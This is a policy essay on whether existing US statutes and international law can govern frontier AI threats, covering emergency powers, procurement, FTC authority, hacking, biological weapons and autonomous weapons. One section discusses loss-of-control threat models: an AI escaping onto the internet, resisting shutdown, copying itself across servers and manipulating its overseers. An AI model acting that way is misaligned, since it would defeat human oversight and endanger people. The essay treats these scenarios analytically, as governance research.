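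A longer lapse is unlikely, judging by Congress's record. Congress has reauthorized parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But the act was out of force for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, a long time for a government that relies on it in emergencies.

The DPA Modernization Act would extend the powers to September 2031 and change some of them. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. Under the bill, the president could use the priority powers in Title I only after a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This restriction may not limit the president much, because presidents declare national emergencies often. LawAI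 counted 71 declarations under the main statute since 1976.

The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. Either fine would be small for a frontier developer, although Rozenshtein points out that defying a DPA order can be a crime. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other fields affect national defense, but it could not control what developers build.

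In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. A good example is the Defense Department's 2025 agreement to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the mining company MP Materials under Title III of the act, which doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. We can learn little from such deals about what a court would allow against an AI developer, though, because a company that receives $400 million has no reason to sue, unlike a developer that loses a product launch.

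### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or block dealings with foreign parties if the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. LawAI suggests that the government could use the act to require foreign developers to take safety measures before selling AI services in the US, or to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling abroad.

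Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA more narrowly, to find out who was renting American computing power. It relied on the emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any deal that might let a foreigner train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. Without such rules, a foreign developer that couldn't buy American chips could rent them instead. The proposal drew much less criticism than the DPA reporting rules, perhaps because it burdened foreign customers more than American developers.

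The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is poorly suited to threats that originate in the United States. If an American company trains a risky model and offers it only to Americans, there may be no foreign transaction to regulate and no foreign threat to justify declaring an emergency. The statute also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". Lawyers don't know whether model weights sent overseas would fall under that exemption. If they do, IEEPA would not cover what is probably the most dangerous kind of transfer.

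In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away. The literal wording might cover many of the computers in a data center, so the section comes closer to a power to shut AI down than anything else on LawAI's list. LawAI says that no president has ever used the section and doubts that courts would apply it to AI.

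### Contracts and consumer protection

The government can also set conditions for companies that want federal contracts. Under the Procurement Act, a president can order agencies to put a requirement in their contracts if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts have applied this test leniently. Federal contracts for refrigerators already require suppliers to track chemicals that damage the ozone layer. LawAI suggests a similar clause that would bar AI contractors from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had judged it safe. The president has less freedom with research grants, because the power to attach conditions to them ultimately belongs to Congress.

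A developer can avoid these conditions by turning down federal work. The government could try to prevent this by forbidding its contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. LawAI calls that novel and aggressive but expects courts to uphold it. This looks like one of the more promising ideas in the memo, since even a developer with no federal contracts needs chips and cloud computing from suppliers that probably have them.

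In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) draw on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries to examine how the government might get developers to protect their models from theft. They see another problem, which is that developers may decline to take part if procurement rules are too strict, so the government has to weaken the rules to keep them in. They conclude that only mandatory standards would cover every high-risk developer, that such standards would offer the best chance of stopping a hostile state, and that they would need an act of Congress.

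Some writers want the president to go ahead anyway. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) treats the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could meet part of that responsibility with the companies' consent, by sharing intelligence with them and helping to vet their staff and test their defenses. They expect this to produce the least security of the four approaches they compare, because only some companies would accept.

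Consumer protection law applies even to companies that do no business with the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to wait for the injury to occur, and it can sometimes pursue a company that gave others the means to deceive people.

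The FTC has already used this vague standard to build something like a body of regulation. It argued that careless handling of customers' data was unfair, and most of the companies it accused settled, agreeing to better security and outside audits. In several cases it made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. LawAI thinks the agency could try the same approach with developers that release models without proper safety work.

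Regulating frontier AI this way would be slow, since the FTC would have to proceed one company at a time. Its staff also know much more about fraud than about weapons, and LawAI found little sign that the agency wanted to take this on. The FTC's power to demand confidential business information for industry studies may be more useful, because the agency can use it without accusing a company of wrongdoing.

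### What the courts would accept

LawAI declined to estimate how these powers would fare in court because too much would depend on the details. The general climate has since become worse for the government.

For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they now decide for themselves what a statute means. The change matters less where Congress has explicitly left a judgment to the president, as it did in parts of the DPA, than for questions of meaning, such as whether a retrained model is a new product or whether releasing an untested model is an "unfair" practice.

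Under the major questions doctrine, courts also want clear authorization from Congress, not just ambiguous wording, before they let officials claim a vast power. Rozenshtein says the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine when it recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The tariffs rested on IEEPA, so the ruling bears directly on plans to use that statute for AI. The ruling probably doesn't threaten ordinary uses of IEEPA, such as blocking sales to particular foreign buyers. Using the statute to impose a general safety regime on American developers because they have some foreign customers would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

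The DPA gives the government a stronger legal basis because Congress plainly meant it to let the president compel companies to do some things. Rozenshtein compares it with the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural law that the government relied on in 2015 and 2016 when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to confer. The government's case under the DPA would weaken the further an order went beyond priority access to an existing product. An order to retrain a model might also raise a free speech objection if courts regard training decisions as editorial choices.

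### Pressure without a lawsuit

These legal doubts matter only if somebody sues. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal DPA order would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. Many disputes would never reach court. As Baker puts it, "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result". A developer that wants export licenses, federal contracts and the goodwill of the White House may agree to a request that no court would enforce.

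In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system, although Congress had passed no licensing law. This is the best practical argument for the middle position, and it may mean that LawAI's "no" was too pessimistic about what the government can get in practice.

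Heath argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that President Trump's June order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Normally, an agency making a rule publishes a draft, takes comments and can be sued over the result. The administration had not published its framework when Conner wrote, and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Companies can't easily challenge terms like these, and the public can't judge whether they are strict enough. A later president could also drop them as easily as President Trump dropped the 2023 reporting rules.

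## The case that superintelligence and loss of control do not fit

The powers that LawAI cataloged all work through people. An official sends an order to a company, and the company obeys, pays a fine or goes to court. Defenders of the third position doubt that there will always be someone to receive the order, or time to send it. They disagree with Afsah and LawAI more about what AI will become than about what the statutes mean.

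### RAND's five problems

Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, drew up an influential list of such threats, which Mitre presented to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre didn't match the problems to particular laws or institutions, but each problem strains a different one.

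AGI might suddenly give one state a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a first cyber strike so effective that the victim can't strike back in cyberspace. This would undermine deterrence, because the attacker would have little retaliation to fear. The law would still forbid the attack, but states would have less reason to obey it.

AGI might also shift the balance of power more gradually by changing what wins wars. For example, finding forces could become easier than hiding them, or many cheap weapons could become more useful than a few precise ones. Mitre thinks military innovation has historically favored states that adopt a technology well over those that invent it. These changes would strain defense planning and procurement, so the problem is mostly one of capacity.

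Nonexperts might use AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains how to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but thinks AI agents and other technologies are also making weapons easier to build. Making a biological weapon is already a crime whoever does it, but police and intelligence agencies, which until now have had fairly few capable people to watch, might have to watch many more.

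Mitre's fourth problem is an AI system with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor. It might escape onto the internet, pursue goals its designers never intended and resist being turned off. Criminal law requires a person to prosecute, attribution in international law requires a state, and sanctions require a target that wants to trade, so none of them was made for such an actor.

Finally, the race to build AGI might cause a war. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead might attack first, even if the belief is wrong. A rival's training run is not an armed attack, so the government could not lawfully claim self-defense and would have to choose between obeying the law and doing what it thought necessary to survive.

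In four of these five cases the old rules still apply, but AI weakens the things that make them work. The fifth, the independent AI system, has no rule addressed to it. Mitre has stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of this work by the analysis company NSI. For instance, a government that hurries to get the wonder weapon first makes the race more dangerous.

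### New capabilities and old threats

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that regulators should separate new threats from familiar ones by asking whether AI lets people do something that was previously impossible, or possible only for a few well-funded actors. If AI only intensifies an old problem, existing frameworks will probably be enough with modest changes.

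Like Afsah, Frazier considers deepfakes an old problem. Frazier considers biological weapons a new one because AI could give small groups an ability that only advanced state programs used to have. The new problems also include cyberattacks by systems that find unknown flaws and spread without human direction.

Privacy is hard to classify. Consent rules assume that people know what they are disclosing, but an AI system can infer pregnancy from someone's purchases or depression from their writing. Frazier regards this as a new capability, but acknowledges that reasonable people might disagree and that the test is only a guide. Later in the article, though, Frazier lists privacy among the problems that existing frameworks can handle with modest changes.

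Frazier's test measures how much AI changes what people can do, not whether the law covers it. An amateur who grows a pathogen with AI's help has a new capability, but the act is already a crime. A familiar threat can also grow until it overwhelms the institution that used to manage it, as might happen if one gang could attack five hundred hospitals at once. The test helps decide which threats to examine first, but it can't determine whether a threat needs a new statute, a bigger budget or both.

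### Defense plans on a slower clock

Three researchers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, develop the military side of the argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They argue that the United States cannot preserve its security with its current defense strategy and the programs it has already funded, many of which are decades from delivery.

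They describe defense planning as relying on two clocks, one for how fast the military develops new systems and one for how fast science gives adversaries new options. Planning works while the two run at roughly the same pace. The first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Its designers therefore had to guess what science would make possible over several decades.

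AI makes such guesses much less reliable. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions of the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, nobody would have matched the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. AI also makes it cheaper to try unlikely ideas. They suggest that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot method for breaking a code, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. If checking an answer costs almost nothing, it may be worth trying methods that each have only a tiny chance of success.

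This is good evidence that science can speed up unexpectedly, but weaker evidence about war. Predicting a protein's structure more accurately is still far from building a working weapon. Generous and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They also recommend large investments in laboratories like their own, which is a reason for some caution about their claims.

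Their main recommendation is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing facility where AI agents would search for new weapons and for weaknesses in American defenses. They think that unless the government tries this at scale, it can't know what its adversaries might discover. They also want closer partnerships with AI companies and a wider variety of ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could disable them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. They say they have found no satisfactory response to weapons that almost anyone could make.

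Most of these proposals need money and reorganization but little change to the law, so the present course could fail even if existing legal powers were adequate. Generous and colleagues make an exception for "rogue AI", meaning AI outside human control. They want the government to study such systems on an isolated computer, keep its detection methods out of AI training data, and prepare response teams, and they say all of this will need supporting legislation.

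### An actor that nobody can compel

Licensing, liability and sanctions depend on the state's ability to make somebody comply. The law professor Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that a superintelligence might predict and neutralize any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people responsible for it. This would put an AI system beyond the law only if it became able to outwit the people trying to control it and nobody the state can compel could still stop it. Both conditions are predictions about technology, which lawyers can't settle by reading statutes.

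The best reply is that AI systems run on computers that people own. A court can order a cloud company to cut off a customer, whatever goals the customer's software has. Chesterman accepts something like this for the near future, arguing that governments can deal with short-term gaps by strengthening existing frameworks. Developers might have to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems closely and set money aside for possible harm. The law already treats a program's mistake as its user's, much as it holds a writer responsible for a slip of the pen. Giving an AI system legal personhood would probably make things worse, because the manufacturer could then argue that the system should pay, and the system might own nothing.

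This reply works as long as somebody can find the relevant computers and turn them off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers AI systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. It cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, which include disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. A legislature could authorize such measures, but they would do enormous damage and might still leave the AI system running, partly because some data centers are shielded. Human ownership of the computers is therefore a much better argument for legally binding the owners early than for relying on the courts after an escape.

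Deterrence by punishment has a similar weakness, because it depends on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid them. Generous and colleagues doubt that an uncontrolled, highly capable AI system would do this, so sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect. They call this a blind spot in security doctrine, which has always assumed human opponents.

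They may be too quick to rule out deterrence. In Mitre's scenario, an AI system resists being turned off because shutdown would stop it from achieving its objective. Such a system has something to lose, so a threat could in principle influence it. But the threat would have to cover every copy of the system, and the system would have to believe that humans could carry it out. A government with that much power over the system could switch it off instead of threatening it.

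It makes more sense to deter the developers, but the effect of a penalty depends on what they expect to happen. Barnett argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. Executives who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will not worry much about a punishment that applies only if one occurs. A penalty for skipping a safety test would influence them more, because they would face it whether or not anything went wrong.

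### Harm that nobody can repair

Liability gives developers the least additional incentive to prevent harm where the stakes are highest. No company could pay for the worst outcomes, and money would not make up for them. A company loses no more by causing harm worth fifty times its assets than by causing harm equal to its assets. If an AI system killed most people or permanently took power away from humanity, no functioning court would exist to hear the case.

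Existing structures include tools that work in advance, such as export licenses and operating licenses for nuclear power plants. Chesterman's suggestion that developers hold financial security would also apply before any harm. These examples show that law can, in principle, deal with irreversible dangers. But each licensing requirement rests on a statute written for that purpose, and the US has no statute requiring a license to train a frontier model.

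Creating a dangerous model may itself be hard to undo. Barnett says that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Developers train a frontier model across many chips and save many intermediate versions. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models, but it would struggle to show a skeptical foreign government that a company had done so.

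### Danger before any hostile act

Much of national security law applies once somebody attacks, spies, exports something or deals with a foreign party. An American company could develop a dangerous AI system before any of that happens. Barnett argues that even a system that is not very dangerous itself may need restraint if it can speed up research that leads to a dangerous successor. The voluntary testing period in Executive Order 14409 offers little protection during that research, because it begins only once a developer has a model for the government to test.

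The government may also know very little about what happens inside these companies. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusually good access to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a sensible commercial reason, and arguably a safety reason too, but because of the redactions, readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

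Still, the threat's private origin is probably the weakest argument that existing structures don't fit. An American company has an address, a bank account and employees who can testify, so the law can reach it far more easily than it can reach a foreign intelligence service. Governments already regulate private laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens before any outbreak occurs. The president might be able to demand Anthropic's redacted evidence under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Ordinary legislation could supply any missing authority, but it would do little against an AI system that had already escaped everyone's control.

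### Losing the option to restrain AI

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *The Closing Window* examines whether governments that later decide to restrain AI development will still be able to.

Under Barnett's plan, governments would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. The plan would eventually need an international agreement. It targets training because training is easier to detect than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

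Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose this option, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as states refusing inspections. The almost irreversible ones include the creation or release of a dangerous model and continued improvement in algorithms.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. At the slowest rate, the same training would take about 400 chips after five years, and at the fastest rate it would take fewer than 30 after two years. Although inspectors could find a building with 100,000 chips, they could hardly search every office that might hold 30.

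Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. New chips could report their location, and governments could keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and require developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents. Export control law might provide for some of these measures. Most AI computing power is also still in relatively few large data centers. So for now, Barnett's evidence is compatible with the view that governments can adapt their existing powers, provided they start soon.

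The advice to act early would have been just as valid in 2020, and will be just as valid in 2035 if nobody has found the threshold by then, so it gives a government little help in deciding how much to sacrifice now. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous system is also very broad, covering any system that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Barnett assumes that existing models fall outside the definition, but models that already accelerate a leading company's research must be close to it. If they are inside it, some of the time available for acting early has already passed.

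### How close such systems are

METR tracks AI progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that pace continued, time horizons would reach a working month, or about 160 hours, roughly nine months later.

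These tasks have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them the easiest kind to train models on. Models did worse when METR tried some tasks that require more judgment. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check. An AI system would need a good deal of judgment to evade a determined government, and a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't show that it could.

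In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working on its own research completed without help 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models. These figures cover short tasks that a person had already chosen, so they are weak evidence about whether the agents could run a research program.

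METR's assessment of Anthropic deals more directly with whether AI is speeding up AI development. As the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz infers that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues.

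This argument relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Measuring this kind of acceleration is difficult in general. Anthropic had published its own report on the risk from automated research in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and framing.

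Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Research at Anthropic doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, so the strictest theories about that bottleneck are wrong, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Legislators might keep up with fast but steady AI progress, whereas an acceleration to superintelligence within a few months would be over before most committees had held a hearing.

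The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have become much more confident that advanced AI will arrive soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This is probably METR's estimate for Anthropic, and if so, the forecast provides little independent support for that estimate.

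### Contested forecasts

Even an accurate forecast of AI's abilities would not show that people will lose control of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects whoever builds superintelligence first to keep it under control and overpower everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of it and then die out or lose power permanently. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without transforming geopolitics or endangering the species.

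The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree mainly about whether control will work. METR's measurements can't show which of them is right. If the replacement camp is right, Afsah's position looks much stronger, because most of the threats would come from people the law already covers. If the dominance camp is right, the law will have a human or a government to apply to, but that human or government may be too powerful for any court or rival state to enforce the law against them. Existing structures could fail against superintelligence even if its owners never lost control of it.

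Brookings' 2025 *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes a milder version of Calo's argument about neglected harms. It recommends that policymakers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, but insists that they also understand the existential threat.

The importance of this disagreement depends on what a government proposes to do. Mitre asked the government to plan for contingencies such as a loss of control, which costs little and would be worthwhile even if the chance of one were small. Requiring developers to report serious incidents is also easy to justify without agreement on the odds of extinction. A worldwide ban on a whole line of research would cost far more, and a government would need much better evidence before it could reasonably ask other states to join.

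## How well existing law deals with people who misuse AI

Judging how the law treats people who misuse AI does not require a forecast about superintelligence, because the systems and the culprits already exist. Afsah's view that existing rules cover most threats should also be strongest here, since there is a human wrongdoer for a court to punish. Hacking, biological weapons and autonomous weapons are good tests because they fall under different bodies of law.

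### Hacking

Someone who breaks into a computer with AI commits the same crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as someone who does it by hand. Prosecutors can often add wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years. The required intent is rarely hard to show. A person who tells an AI agent to find vulnerable companies and steal from them intends the break-ins, even without knowing which companies the agent will pick.

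Existing law deals less well with people who supply the tools. In Britain, it is a crime to supply a program believing that someone will probably use it for hacking. The US has no equally general offense, and when it joined the main international convention on cybercrime, it reserved the right not to punish the sale of some attack tools. American prosecutors instead charge the seller with conspiracy or with aiding a break-in, so they have to prove that the seller meant to help. This works against someone who advertises a ransomware-writing model on a criminal forum, but probably not against someone who strips the safeguards from a freely available model and publishes the result without encouraging any crime.

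Police and prosecutors have used existing computer crime laws against some AI-assisted hackers. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man with no technical background who had used chatbots to write ransomware. In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three teenagers on suspicion of using a program they had improved with ChatGPT to break into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile.

In some of the best-documented cases of AI misuse, an AI company stopped the attacker. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from and extort at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of those attacks succeeded. In both cases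 Anthropic closed the accounts and told the authorities. A company can act far faster than a prosecutor because it doesn't have to prove a crime. But the attacker can then open another account or switch to a model that runs on their own computers.

These cases also show how much one attacker can now do. In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, with limited technical skill. The attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon said the attacker usually gave up on well-defended systems and moved on to easier ones.

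In *The Algorithm and the Alliance*, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, argues that institutions built to handle rare incidents will fail when there are many. Dhar gives the example of deepfakes before the 2024 US election. Governments could identify and answer a single fake within hours, but nobody can convene a crisis response for ten thousand of them. Likewise, investigations that take weeks to establish who carried out an attack stop being useful once attacks happen daily.

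Dhar gives no figures, but older ones suggest that case-by-case enforcement against hackers was failing before AI made any difference. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that American authorities took action against the culprit in about 3 of every 1,000 malicious cyber incidents. The FBI's complaint center received roughly 860,000 reports of internet crime in 2024, with losses above $16 billion. Most of these were frauds, not break-ins, but the same investigators handle both. If AI doubled the number of attacks, the already very low chance of being caught would fall slightly.

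The effect on enforcement also depends on whether AI creates more criminals or lets each criminal commit more crimes. If one person can use AI to attack 600 networks, arresting that person prevents more harm than it used to, but if AI lets 600 people who couldn't hack before attack one network each, the police have 600 cases. The Japanese arrests and the Amazon case suggest that AI is doing some of both, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

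The government has some authority that works on a large scale. Since 2016, a federal judge has been able to issue a single warrant covering infected computers in many districts. The FBI has used such warrants to delete malware from victims' computers without arresting anyone. One operation, announced in January 2025, covered more than 4,000 computers. The FBI can also seize the servers criminals use to run their attacks. The main limit on this authority is the national border, since Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens.

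Existing law covers hacking well, except for the gap for suppliers. Enforcement authority is good at home but poor abroad. The main shortfall is in capacity, and it predates AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking, which moves existing staff from other cases but adds none. More investigators would help, but better-defended networks might help more, since Amazon's attacker readily gave up on them.

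### Biological weapons

The rules against biological weapons are broader than the rules against hacking. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, nearly every state has promised never to develop or keep biological agents that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty deliberately doesn't list forbidden agents, so it covers those designed with the help of AI. It also requires each state to ban such weapons on its own territory. A 2004 Security Council resolution extends a similar duty to states that never joined.

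In the US, anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can get life in prison, as can anyone who attempts or conspires to do so. Prosecutors can also bring charges without proving a plan to attack, because it is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

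Because a single attack could do enormous harm, the US also controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. When an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995, possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors could convict him only of wire fraud for lying to the supplier. Congress tightened the law the next year and again after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed agents and toxins must now register with the government, and the FBI runs background checks on the people who handle them.

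Someone who can't buy a biological agent might try to make one from synthetic DNA, which companies produce to order. Many of these companies compare orders with known sequences of concern and check who the customer is. Members of an industry consortium have agreed to do both, and the consortium estimates that they hold about 80 percent of the world market. Through 2025, no federal law required DNA companies to screen orders or customers. The Biden administration instead told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those requirements within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Even a strict condition on federal funding wouldn't bind buyers without federal funding.

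Neither the registration rules nor DNA screening applies to a chatbot that explains a laboratory method, because the chatbot does not possess a biological agent or order DNA. The closest law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making one. But it covers only people who intend the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or who know that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such intent and usually does not know who is asking. The developer may have a strong commercial reason to make the model refuse dangerous questions, but little in criminal law requires it.

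How much this gap matters depends on whether AI actually helps people in a laboratory. The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The trial gave a set of biology tasks to 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The main analysis counted anyone who dropped out or missed more than four of the 39 sessions as not having finished. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

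AI made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This is reassuring about the models of that time. Knowing what to do in a laboratory is apparently still far from being able to do it, so relying on written tests is dangerous, since the same models did very well on them.

However, the result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, their best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The participants were also novices, and a terrorist group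 with one trained biologist might benefit differently. The models tested are now more than a year out of date.

Developers' own assessments of newer models are less comforting. Anthropic uses two risk thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

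Anthropic chose these thresholds, ran the assessments and decided what safeguards should follow. Executive Order 14409 doesn't change that, because its testing framework covers only models that are good at cyber operations. This is the clearest gap in the rules among the three cases. The law on attackers is about as complete as a legislature could make it, but a prosecution comes too late to stop an epidemic. Prevention has to happen earlier, when somebody asks a model for help or orders DNA, and at that stage the US has relied on the goodwill of companies. Agencies can attach conditions to their grants, but a duty on every DNA company and every developer would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Capacity is a smaller problem here than in the hacking case, because many companies already have the software and staff for screening.

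### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Unlike hacking a hospital, using one is not obviously wrong. Supporters of existing law say that the law of war already governs it, because that law binds the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they choose. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains Article 36, those people must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must respect the usual limits on harm to civilians. A commander who can't meet those duties with a particular weapon may not use it.

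Even some supporters of a new treaty accept this argument. Georgia Hinds, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that "the commander remains accountable" and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law."

Even a commander who is accountable in principle can be hard to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Suppose a commander releases a hundred drones that passed every test, and one attacks an ambulance that its software mistook for an armored car. The commander did not intend to hit an ambulance and may have had no reason to expect it. The state may still owe compensation, since it is responsible for what its armed forces do, but there may be no individual to punish. Sometimes that is the right outcome, as when an ordinary missile malfunctions. It becomes a problem if commanders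 can avoid responsibility by using weapons whose behavior they don't understand.

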